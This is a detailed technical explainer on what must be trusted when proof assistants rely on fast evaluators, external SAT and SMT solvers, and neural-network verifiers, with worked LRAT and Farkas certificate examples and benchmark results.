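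Georges Gonthier used reflection in his proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 2005. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The known proofs require a computer to examine hundreds of map fragments, 633 in the version that Gonthier followed. He wrote the program that does this in Rocq's own language and proved it correct, and Rocq's kernel ran it.

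Reflection needs a kernel that can evaluate functions. Rocq's and Lean's kernels already do this when they compare types. HOL Light's kernel has no evaluator, so every calculation there becomes a long proof.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how much work and computing time a very large proof can take. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014, mostly in HOL Light. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts it at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. One part, a collection of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours to check. The team divided this part among many separate runs of HOL Light, but HOL Light can't pass a theorem from one run to another without repeating its proof. To combine the results, the team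 used a modified version that accepted theorems from other runs, which added the modification to the trusted base.

### Arithmetic inside Lean's kernel

If the braking network has 100 weights, `ok` performs about four million multiplications, so the speed of each one matters. Lean's kernel stores whole numbers compactly and sends additions, multiplications and some other operations to a library, usually GMP. *Natural numbers*, an older page of Lean's documentation, gives an example in which the kernel directly calculates the product of 10^15 and 2 × 10^18 to confirm it, which would take more than 10^33 steps with the unary rules.

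The unary rules still define multiplication in Lean, so users have to trust that GMP always gives the same results as those rules. If the two differed on even one product, someone could prove one result from the rules and the other with GMP, and then derive 0 = 1.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, describes built-in arithmetic as an optional extension of the kernel. Other checkers probably rely on a number library too, but the guide points out that users can compare results from several checkers. The checker nanoda, for example, uses a library that shares no code with GMP, so for users who compare results, a fault in either library matters only if the other gives the same wrong answer.

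### Faster evaluators in Rocq

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes Rocq's ordinary evaluator as rather slow. Rocq's developers therefore added two faster evaluators to the kernel. The first, `vm_compute`, translates a function into simple instructions for a virtual machine. The second, `native_compute`, translates it into OCaml, compiles that to machine code and runs the result. Users already trust the OCaml compiler to compile the kernel, but with `native_compute` they must also trust it to compile new code for each proof.

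These evaluators have caused many of Rocq's soundness bugs. The developers' list, *critical-bugs.md*, contained 49 fixed bugs as of version 8.20, and 18 of them involved the virtual machine or native compilation. In one case, the virtual machine confused some values of types with more than 256 alternatives, which let users prove "false". In another, `native_compute` translated two different names into the same OCaml name, so a user could make "true" and "false" identical.

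Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit a bug in Rocq by accident. The resulting error in the compiler would also have to get past everyone who reads or tests the code. This is a good argument for trusting proofs by honest authors, but it doesn't apply when the author is looking for such a bug.

Rocq's separate checker, `coqchk`, contains neither of the fast evaluators, so bugs that occur only in them cannot affect it, but it has to repeat the calculations more slowly. Comparing the evaluators is less reliable because they can share a fault. *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a forum post, reports a multiplication bug that made all three evaluators calculate 2^32 × 2^31 as 2^64 instead of 2^63.

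Rocq also has built-in floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that most neural networks use. Melquiond's 2026 slides, *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, give compact storage and speed as the reasons for such built-in types. Rocq's manual explains that the rules for floating-point operations are axioms, and the fast evaluators assume that the processor follows the IEEE 754 standard for rounding. If the braking proof used floating-point numbers, it would therefore depend on the arithmetic circuits of the computer that checks it. In the first releases with this feature, the axiom for "less than or equal to" was wrong and made "false" provable.

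### Lean's `native_decide`

The Lean command `native_decide` bypasses the kernel's evaluator. It compiles a function that returns "true" or "false" and runs it. If the answer is "true", the command adds that result to the proof as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

Users of `native_decide` have to trust Lean's compiler, the C compiler that processes its output, and any replacement code in the libraries. Lean programmers can mark a function with `implemented_by` to make the compiler use different, usually faster, code for it. Suppose a library defines f(n) = n + 1, but the replacement code returns n. The kernel can prove that f(0) = 1 and `native_decide` can prove that f(0) = 0, which gives 0 = 1.

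In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that users were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". At the time, every such proof listed the same general axioms, whatever it had calculated. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each calculation its own axiom, which states the result the proof assumes. A sceptic can now see that result and try to confirm it in another way, though the change doesn't make the result more likely to be correct.

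The command `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-size integers, relies on the same mechanism as `native_decide`. It sends the problem to a SAT solver and runs a compiled checker on the solver's certificate, so users have to trust that the compiled checker runs correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls such uses generally trustworthy because the additional trusted code is fixed and vetted. Using `native_decide` directly is riskier when the person writing the proof can also supply replacement code.

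### What each speed-up costs

A speed-up requires no additional trust if the kernel still checks every step by its old rules. Otherwise, the new code needs a one-time proof of correctness in a system that users already trust. Without that proof, any code that can decide whether a theorem is accepted stays in the trusted base for as long as people use it.

| Speed-up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Binary notation, hints | No trust, but more preparation or storage |
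| Reflection with the existing evaluator | One proof that the function is correct |
| Candle's built-in computation | One extension of the kernel's soundness proof, to be updated if the code changes |
| Lean's built-in arithmetic | Lasting trust in a number library |
| Rocq's fast evaluators | Lasting trust in code that must handle any function |
| `native_decide` | Trust in compilers and replacement code, for every theorem that uses it |

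`native_decide` adds the most trusted code, but it is the easiest to exclude because each use leaves an axiom that anyone can find. `vm_compute` leaves no such axiom, so users have to search the proof itself or recheck it with `coqchk`.

### The Lean developments of 2026

Enormous proofs now come from AI systems as well as from large calculations. In August 2026, Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so none of it depends on `native_decide`. By comparison, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines. The largest development mentioned in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem,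 a result in information theory, which has more than 50 million lines.

These files contain less mathematics than their line counts suggest. By Claude's own assessment, about a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files are copies of material elsewhere in the proof, and 31% of the bytes are automatically generated preambles. But Lean still has to process the copies. According to Claude, building the whole proof from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory.

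To use an external checker, Lean has to write out the entire development in full detail. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of checkers, the file for Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes. Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check it. If these figures grow in proportion to the source code, 50 million lines would produce a file of about 120 gigabytes, and the kernel would need about 11 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory to check it. De Moura reports that Lean users are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. At that size, the same kernel would need more than nine days and about 4 terabytes of memory. The fastest checker in the comparison took only 63 seconds for Mathlib but still used half as much memory as the official kernel, so memory would remain a problem.

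De Moura says that the current approach to external checking does not scale to developments of this size, and that his team is working on binary export formats and incremental checking. The current format is text, which takes more space and is slower to read than binary. An incremental checker would keep its earlier results and examine only what has changed.

Both changes could enlarge the trusted base. The checker needs code to read a binary file, and a malicious file can exploit mistakes in that code. Lean's tool for rechecking compiled files, `lean4checker`, doesn't validate their format, and The Lean Language Reference warns that an attacker could exploit this. Rocq's `coqchk` had a similar weakness. Until version 8.19, a specially made file could cause it to run arbitrary code.

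An incremental checker also has to keep a reliable record of what it has already checked. The platform on which Claude wrote the Fermat proof, for example, checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both would pass, although neither had a proof. Claude's plan for the recheck therefore included a search for circular dependencies. The team then built all 29,511 theorems as one Lean project, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the complete proof. A checker that skips this complete run has to rule out circular dependencies itself and detect when a change to one theorem affects others that depend on it.

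## How can answers from untrusted solvers be accepted?

Much of the work in a large proof is finding factors, integrals, solutions of equations and the like. Specialised programs do this much faster than proof assistants, but they make mistakes. In *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, Harrison (1994) gave the example of the computer algebra system Maple, which calculated the area under √(x²) between −1 and 1 as 0. The correct area is 1, because √(x²) is the absolute value of x.

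Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, connected Maple to the proof assistant HOL so that Maple searched for solutions and HOL checked them. HOL proves each result by its own rules, so Maple stays outside the trusted base. Harrison's talk shows how this works for the integral of sin³u from 0 to t:

1. Maple returns the formula F(t) = −⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔.
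2. HOL differentiates F. The result should equal sin³t, but neither program manages to simplify it to that.
3. HOL subtracts sin³t from the result and writes x for sin t and y for cos t. It now has to show that −⅓(2xy² − x³) + ⅔x − x³ is 0.
4. Maple factorises this expression as −⅔x(x² + y² − 1), and HOL confirms the factorisation by multiplying it out.
5. Since sin²t + cos²t = 1, the expression is 0. The derivative of F is therefore sin³t, and because F(0) = 0, F(t) is the integral.

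### Which answers are easy to check?

Harrison pointed out in the 1994 talk that solutions of equations are easy to check, and in *Combination and certification of proof tools* (2013) that factorisations and indefinite integrals are too. Definite integrals are much harder, because the answer can be a single number, which can't be checked by differentiation. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk obtained two values for the same definite integral from Maple, 0.41 from a general formula and 1.97 by direct calculation.

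Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. Davenport (2024) notes in *Towards Verified Polynomial Factorisation* that it is relatively easy to confirm a polynomial's factors, but much harder to confirm that those factors cannot be factored further.

Sometimes a theorem makes a short certificate possible even for such a claim. For example, HOL Light uses Pocklington's theorem to prove that numbers are prime. It states that n is prime if there are whole numbers a and q such that:

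- q divides n − 1, and q² is at least n
- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n
- for every prime p that divides q, the number a^((n−1)/p) − 1 has no factor in common with n.

For n = 8,053, the numbers a = 2 and q = 122 work. The primes that divide 122 are 2 and 61, so the checker has to examine 2^4026 − 1 and 2^132 − 1. Divided by 8,053, they leave remainders of 8,051 and 6,693, neither of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 8,053. The check takes a few dozen multiplications.

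Linear inequalities have simple certificates too. Suppose a solver reports that no numbers satisfy x ≤ 2, y ≤ 3 and x + y ≥ 6. Adding the first two inequalities gives x + y ≤ 5, which contradicts the third. The certificate consists of the multiplier for each inequality, which is 1 for all three here. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities have no solution in the real numbers. If the variables must be whole numbers, certificates are harder to produce.

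### Three ways to use a solver

A proof assistant can accept a solver's answer without checking it. Isabelle allows this through "oracles" and warns readers by tagging every theorem that depends on one. But the trusted base still grows to include the whole solver and the code that translates problems for it.

A proof assistant can also replay the solver's reasoning, turning each step into applications of the kernel's rules. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but the resulting proof can be very large. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) tested a Mathlib command that replays SAT proofs this way. The command ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate.

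Proof by reflection offers a third way. Someone writes a checker and proves a theorem about it once:

for every formula F and every certificate P, if check(F, P) = true, then F has no solution.

The theorem covers every possible P, so it doesn't matter whether P comes from a good solver, a faulty one or an attacker. The proof assistant only has to run the checker.

| Use of the solver | Addition to the trusted base | Main cost |
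|---|---|---|
| Believe its answer | The solver and the translation | None |
| Replay its reasoning | Nothing | Time and memory for every step |
| Run a checker proved sound | Nothing if the kernel runs the checker; otherwise the compiler and runtime | A soundness proof, to be updated when the format changes |

Proving a solver correct would make certificates unnecessary, but *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) reports that verified SAT solvers are not yet fast enough to compete with unverified ones. Provers also change often and contain experimental ideas (Chihani, Miller and Renaud, *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*), so a correctness proof would soon be out of date.

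### A SAT certificate, step by step

A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that make every clause in a list true. Each clause joins variables with "or", some with "not" in front. Engineers could describe "an input on which the braking network fails" in clauses and hope the solver finds no solution. If it reports that none exists, they need a certificate to check that answer without trusting the solver.

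A certificate in the older DRAT format lists new clauses until it reaches a contradiction, but the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each new one. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which lists those earlier clauses as hints. An untrusted program can find and add the hints, because a wrong hint can only make the check fail.

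Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates the hints with four clauses that cannot all be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

LRAT writes x as 1 and y as 2, with a minus sign for "not". The certificate has two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains the number of a new clause, the clause itself and the hints. A 0 ends the clause and another ends the hints. The line for clause 5 therefore adds the clause "x", with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker handles it as follows:

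1. It assumes the opposite of the new clause, that x is false.
2. Clause 1 is "x or y", so y must be true.
3. Clause 2 is "x or not y", and both halves are now false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts "x" as clause 5.

The line for clause 6 adds the empty clause, which contains no variables and can never be true. The checker has nothing to assume, so it goes straight to the hints:

1. Clause 5 makes x true.
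2. Clause 3 is "not x or y", so y must be true.
3. Clause 4 is "not x or not y", and both halves are false. The checker accepts the empty clause, which proves that the original four clauses have no solution.

If the hints for clause 5 were 1 and 3, the checker would find that clause 3 is true when x is false. It would reach no contradiction and would reject the certificate, even though "x" follows from the four clauses.

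Real certificates also contain lines that delete clauses to save memory. Deleting a clause only removes a restriction, so it cannot create a contradiction. Another kind of step, called RAT, adds a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones but never makes a solvable set of clauses unsolvable. Solvers use RAT steps, for example, to avoid checking symmetric cases separately.

### cake_lpr

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues verified two LRAT checkers, one in Rocq and one in the proof assistant ACL2. Users of the Rocq version have to trust the program that converts it into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the code that reads the files.

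Tan and colleagues removed all of these from the trusted base of their own checker, cake_lpr. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so their theorem applies to the machine code. According to their short guide, *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, the theorem guarantees that if the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file named in the command exists and describes a formula with no solution. The theorem does not rule out the program running out of memory. Users still have to trust the proof assistant HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and CakeML's assumptions about how the operating system handles files.

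This extra assurance slows checking only slightly. On 97 LRAT certificates for problems from a 2019 solver competition, cake_lpr accepted every one within the time limit of 5,000 seconds. The ACL2 checker accepted 96 and was slightly faster on average. The Rocq checker accepted 36 and ran out of time on the rest.

However, cake_lpr prints a line of text, which a proof assistant cannot use as a theorem. In 2024, Subercaseaux and colleagues used cake_lpr in a Lean proof that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. They had to record its results as an axiom. As Szeider points out, no proof connected the results to the axiom, so readers had to trust the code that wrote it.

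Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, runs a verified checker inside Lean while the solver is still writing the certificate, and produces a Lean theorem. Its users have to trust Lean's compiler and 171 lines of code that read the incoming data. On a 276-megabyte certificate, lrat-catcher took 13.1 seconds of processor time, compared with 8.3 for cake_lpr and 2.8 for an unverified checker.

The approach also works on a much larger scale. One of Szeider's theorems is that if every number from 1 to 312 is colored red or blue, there are three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones. The certificates total 25.9 terabytes and took 4,045 processor-hours to find and another 1,087 to check.

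Szeider also checked 174 terabytes of certificates for the hexagon problem without a failure, but does not claim to have proved the theorem. An early version of the tool had used the same name for the incoming data in all 312,418 cases. Under its axioms, one stream of data therefore refuted many different formulas. This is impossible, so the axioms together would have made every statement provable.

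### Why SMT answers are harder to certify

An SMT solver adds arithmetic and other theories to a SAT solver. Suppose a formula contains "v > 25" and "v < 20". The SAT solver treats these as unrelated true-or-false variables, so it may make both true. The arithmetic part of the solver then adds the clause "not v > 25, or not v < 20". A certificate has to justify this clause, for instance with multipliers for the two inequalities, before LRAT-style hints can refer to it.

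When a formula contains a quantifier, such as "for every speed v", the solver has to choose particular values of v to work with, and the certificate has to list them. Solvers also simplify formulas before searching. The certificate has to justify these simplifications too, because a wrong one can make the answer false even if every later step is correct.

The RAT steps used in SAT certificates are unsafe in SMT certificates. They guarantee that the true-or-false variables still have a solution, but that solution might make both "v > 25" and "v < 20" true. Philipp, who had AI agents build verified checkers for several kinds of solver, therefore excluded RAT steps from the SMT certificates.

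An SMT checker has many more rules to cover. The proof format of cvc5, a leading SMT solver, has more than 660. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Lean-SMT*, describe lean-smt, a Lean tool that replays cvc5's proofs and supports about 200 of the rules. They proved a matching Lean theorem for most of the supported rules.

The translation between the two logics can also introduce errors. In the logic SMT solvers use, every type has at least one member, so a solver may conclude from "every obstacle is visible" that some obstacle is visible. Lean allows empty types, and the conclusion is false if there are no obstacles. lean-smt rejects any step that relies on such a conclusion unless Lean can show that the type has a member.

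### SMT tools in proof assistants

Isabelle's Sledgehammer sends a user's goal to several external provers, along with up to several hundred library lemmas that might help. When an SMT solver finds a proof, Sledgehammer can replay it step by step. It can also keep only the list of lemmas the solver used. Metis, a small prover inside Isabelle, then searches for its own proof from those few lemmas. In both cases Isabelle's kernel checks the result.

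SMTCoq runs a verified checker in Rocq instead of replaying each step. This is fast, but any change to the solver's proof format requires a new soundness proof. SMTCoq accepts proofs only from CVC4 and from versions of veriT up to 2016. Mohamed and colleagues chose replay for lean-smt partly because cvc5's format was still changing, and partly because Lean's kernel runs a checker more slowly than Rocq's.

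Other tools check SMT proofs outside a proof assistant. Carcara checks proofs in Alethe, a format designed for use by different solvers, and fills in missing detail. Philipp notes that Carcara is unverified and skips some steps, so users have to trust it unless a proof assistant replays the completed proof. Ethos, an unverified checker written in C++, checks cvc5's proofs.

Mohamed and colleagues compared several of these tools on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer generated and 24,817 from a solver competition. Some of cvc5's proofs contain holes (steps without a justification), so the last column counts only complete proofs.

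| Problems | Solver and checker | Proofs found | Complete proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | cvc5 and lean-smt | 2,868 | 2,847 |
| Sledgehammer | veriT and Sledgehammer | 2,211 | 2,180 |
| Competition | cvc5 and lean-smt | 21,595 | 14,099 |
| Competition | cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 18,018 |
| Competition | veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 |

On the Sledgehammer problems, lean-smt did better mainly because its solver, cvc5, is stronger than veriT. Lean-smt replayed 98% of the proofs in less than a second. On the competition problems, it fully checked only 65% of the proofs that cvc5 found, compared with 84% for Ethos. It was also usually up to ten times slower than Ethos. SMTCoq checked every proof it received, but veriT found few in a format SMTCoq could read.

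Lean-smt does not yet support fixed-size integers. Lean's `bv_decide` handles them by translating the problem into SAT, with each bit as a true-or-false variable and each operation, such as addition, as a logical circuit. A Lean proof shows that this translation is correct. A SAT solver then produces an LRAT certificate, which Lean checks with the same verified checker that Szeider's tool uses. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) presents a tool that relies on `bv_decide` for this step.

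### Tying a certificate to the problem

A certificate can be valid and still refute a different problem from the one the engineers posed. Philipp found this fault in Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces proofs. SMT problems often come as scripts that can add an assumption and later withdraw it. Suppose a script states that the car's speed is 20, adds that the speed is 25, withdraws the second assumption, and then asks whether the remaining assumptions have a solution. They do, but Sundance ignored the command to withdraw an assumption, so it reported that scripts like this one had no solution and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because the assumptions Sundance had used did contradict each other.

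The checker therefore has to read the original problem, not the solver's version of it. Philipp's SMT checkers do this with their own parser and certify an answer only if every assumption used to derive the contradiction is active at the script's satisfiability query. The parser is then part of the trusted base, because a sound checker can still certify the wrong answer if the parser misreads the problem. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk in cake_lpr by proving that if a program writes any well-formed formula to a file in the standard format, the parser recovers exactly that formula.

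Szeider recommends proving the connection between the problem and its clauses inside the proof assistant. Engineers use Lean to write the program that translates their problem into clauses, and prove that if the clauses have no solution, the original statement is true. The certificate then has to refute exactly those clauses. A mistake in the translation makes the proof fail, and people only have to check that the original statement means what they intend.

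In the braking example, that statement contains the network's weights and the braking distance for each speed. If the solver worked from an older copy of the weights, its certificate would not match the clauses for the current network, and Lean would reject it.

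## Can a verdict about a neural network be checked independently?

The braking network takes only two numbers, in steps of 0.1, so a computer can try all of the roughly 39,000 inputs on which it has to brake. Most networks have far too many possible inputs for that. An image classifier that takes 3,072 numbers would have 2^3072 possible inputs even if each number could have only two values. Engineers therefore use neural-network verifiers, programs that check a whole region of inputs at once.

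A verifier receives a network N, a region of inputs P and a set of forbidden outputs Q, and answers one question:

is there an input x in P for which N(x) is in Q?

For the braking network, P contains every speed and distance at which the car has to brake, and Q contains every score of zero or less. If the answer is "yes", the verifier supplies x, and anyone can run the network on x to confirm it. If the answer is "no", the network is safe on all of P, but running it on a single input can't confirm that.

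A verifier can wrongly answer "no". In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that verifiers contain bugs and that they repeatedly transform large sets of equations using rounded numbers, so rounding errors can add up to a false conclusion. Proving a verifier correct would avoid this, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier because of its size and complexity. The alternative, as with SAT and SMT solvers, is to produce a certificate for each "no".

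These certificates can be very long. The verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. Roughly, this means that a "yes" is easy to confirm but may be hard to find. If every correct "no" also had a reasonably short certificate, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and nobody knows whether they are.

### ReLU units and case splits

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by its weights, and adds a constant. If the result is z, the unit outputs

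ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A unit is inactive and outputs 0 if z is negative, and is active and outputs z if z is positive. (At z = 0 both descriptions fit.) In each of these two phases, the output is a linear function of the input. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the verifier only has to find out whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution.

If the verifier hasn't determined a unit's phase, it can split the problem into two cases, one for each phase, and examine them separately. With n units there could be 2ⁿ cases. But in practice, many units can only be in one phase for the inputs in P, and a contradiction often appears after a few splits.

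Farkas' lemma supplies the certificate for each case. It applies to any list of linear equations and inequalities, with the inequalities written as "expression ≤ number". The list has no solution exactly when someone can multiply each line by a number and add the results so that the variables cancel and leave "0 ≤ c" for some negative c. Equations can have any multiplier, but the multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality.

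A checker needs only the easy half of the lemma, which is that if such multipliers exist, there is no solution. Any values that satisfied every line would also satisfy the sum, but the sum requires 0 to be less than or equal to a negative number, which is impossible.

### A complete certificate for a small network

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLUs and an output y:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(x − 1)
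- y = a − b

The input region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and an output y is forbidden if it is at least 1.1. As x grows from 0 to 1, y also grows from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. Since y never reaches 1.1, the correct answer is "no".

Since x is never negative in this region, the first unit always outputs x, so a = x. The second unit changes phase at x = 1, so the verifier splits there. If x ≤ 1, then b = 0. If x ≥ 1, then b = x − 1, which is the same as x − b = 1. The certificate gives a multiplier for each line in each case:

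| Line | Where it comes from | Multiplier if x ≤ 1 | Multiplier if x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −y ≤ −1.1 | Forbidden output | 1 | 1 |
| y − a + b = 0 | Output of the network | 1 | 1 |
| a − x = 0 | First unit, active | 1 | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | First case | 1 | Not available |
| b = 0 | Second unit, inactive | −1 | Not available |
| x − b = 1 | Second unit, active | Not available | 1 |

The checker adds up the lines for the case x ≤ 1:

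1. The left-hand sides give −y + (y − a + b) + (a − x) + x − b, which is 0.
2. The right-hand sides give −1.1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 0, which is −0.1.
3. The sum is 0 ≤ −0.1, so this case has no solution.

It then does the same for x ≥ 1:

1. The left-hand sides give −y + (y − a + b) + (a − x) + (x − b), which is 0.
2. The right-hand sides give −1.1 + 0 + 0 + 1, which is −0.1.
3. The sum is again 0 ≤ −0.1.

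The checker also has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole region. Without the second case, the certificate would not cover inputs between 1 and 2.

If the forbidden outputs started at 0.9 instead of 1.1, the first sum would be 0 ≤ 0.1, which is not a contradiction. No other multipliers would give a contradiction either, because the input 0.95 produces the forbidden output 0.95.

### Proof trees in Marabou

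Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splitting with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear problems. As far as they knew, no earlier verifier could produce a proof for a "no" answer.

Marabou's certificate is a tree with the original question at its root. Wherever the verifier split a case, the tree branches in two. Each leaf holds the evidence that its case is impossible, usually a list of multipliers. The checker works through the tree as follows:

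1. It confirms that the root matches the question the user asked.
2. At each branching, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and adds the corresponding equations and limits.
3. At each leaf, it combines the equations using the multipliers and looks for a contradiction.

A leaf needs multipliers only for the equations, because the checker can work out the others from the upper and lower limits of each variable. For the case x ≤ 1 above, multiplying the equations in the second and third lines by −1 and adding them gives x − y − b = 0. But x is at most 1, y is at least 1.1 and b is 0, so the left-hand side is at most −0.1 and cannot be 0.

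A verifier may tighten a variable's limits many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one to justify its current lower limit and one to justify its current upper limit. When a limit changes, Marabou updates the list so that it still derives the new limit from the original ones. For n variables and m equations, the memory for these lists grows at most in proportion to n × m, however many changes there are. Isac and colleagues gave this bound but did not report how much memory Marabou used.

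Some limits follow from the shape of the ReLU function rather than from adding up equations. For example, a unit's input is never greater than its output, so an upper limit of 5 on the output is also an upper limit on the input. The tree records such steps as lemmas, and the checker compares each one with a fixed list of permitted rules.

Lemmas can make proofs much shorter. Isac and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-unit network in which the second unit's input is −2 times the first unit's output. Their proof splits on both units and has three leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) handles the same connection with a lemma and no splits. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the second unit's input is never positive and its output is always 0. The forbidden behaviour requires an output of at least 0.25, so it cannot occur.

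### How well the certificates worked

Isac and colleagues tested Marabou on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The researchers checked four properties of each network, for a total of 180 questions, and Marabou returned "no" for 113 of them.

The 113 proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, but these were spread over 16 trees, so it fully accepted just 97 of the 113 trees (86%). The researchers then gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates more precisely. It confirmed each one in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers had been right even though some of its proofs were wrong. The researchers suggest using cvc5's own proofs to repair such trees.

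Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than finding them. The figure may understate the slowdown, because the researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening limits, which could not yet produce proofs. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reported that proof production still worked with only some of the verifier's features.

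Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the question before the search begins, remained enabled but produced no proof. If a preprocessing mistake changes the question, the checker can correctly accept a certificate for the wrong question, as happened with the SMT solver Sundance.

Larger networks can also produce much larger trees. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. The proof for even a small network may take a lot of memory.

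### A checker with its own proof

Isac and colleagues treated their checker as trusted code. It is a C++ program that, like Marabou, uses rounded numbers, so a rounding error could in principle make a sum look like a contradiction when it isn't one. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a proof assistant that can also run the programs it analyzes, so the program that checks certificates is the same one the proof describes. The new checker uses exact numbers, so rounding cannot affect its verdict.

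The researchers used Imandra to prove that the checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a proof tree, the question at the root has no solution. The question consists of the network's equations, the upper and lower limits of all variables, and the list of ReLUs. The soundness proof works from the leaves of the tree up to the root. For a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which took nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra, including auxiliary results. For a branching, it shows that any solution to the question before the split also solves one of the two cases after it, so if neither case has a solution, the earlier question has none either.

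They tested the checker on a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between vehicles, and on networks with 32 ReLUs that steer a robot. They used only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. Both checkers accepted all of them:

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to find the answer | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
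| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker was roughly 900 to 8,000 times slower than the unverified one. It took almost five times as long as Marabou needed to find the answers, although checking an answer usually takes less time than finding it. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic causes part of the delay. They also attribute it to the checker's use of linked lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, especially when most of the entries are 0. The second problem looks easier to fix, since a checker can use a faster data structure and still calculate exactly.

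The soundness proof does not yet cover the lemmas about ReLUs, which keep proofs short. Desmartin and colleagues wrote code to check these lemmas but have not proved the rules correct, so they switched them off for their tests, even though they consider the lemmas essential for larger networks. For now, users who want a fully verified check have to do without them.

### Certificates for bound propagation

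Unlike Marabou, the fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output layer by layer, usually on a graphics processor. The leading example is alpha-beta-CROWN.

The small network from before shows the basic idea. A verifier can replace a ReLU with a straight line that is never above it, because ReLU(z) ≥ λz for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Applied to the second unit, this gives b ≥ λ(x − 1), and therefore

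y = x − b ≤ x − λ(x − 1).

With λ = 0, the upper limit on y is x, which can be as high as 2, so the verifier cannot rule out y = 1.1. With λ = 1, the limit is x − (x − 1) = 1, which rules out every forbidden output without a case split.

Alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. If the limits are still too loose, it splits the input region into smaller parts, where straight lines fit the network better. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of these parts at once.

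A certificate for such a verifier could list the parts and the slopes chosen for each. The checker would recalculate the limits exactly and confirm that the parts cover the whole region. It would not have to trust the search for slopes, since every λ between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit and a bad choice only makes that limit looser. But the checker would have to repeat, with slower arithmetic, a calculation that the verifier spread over thousands of parallel processes.

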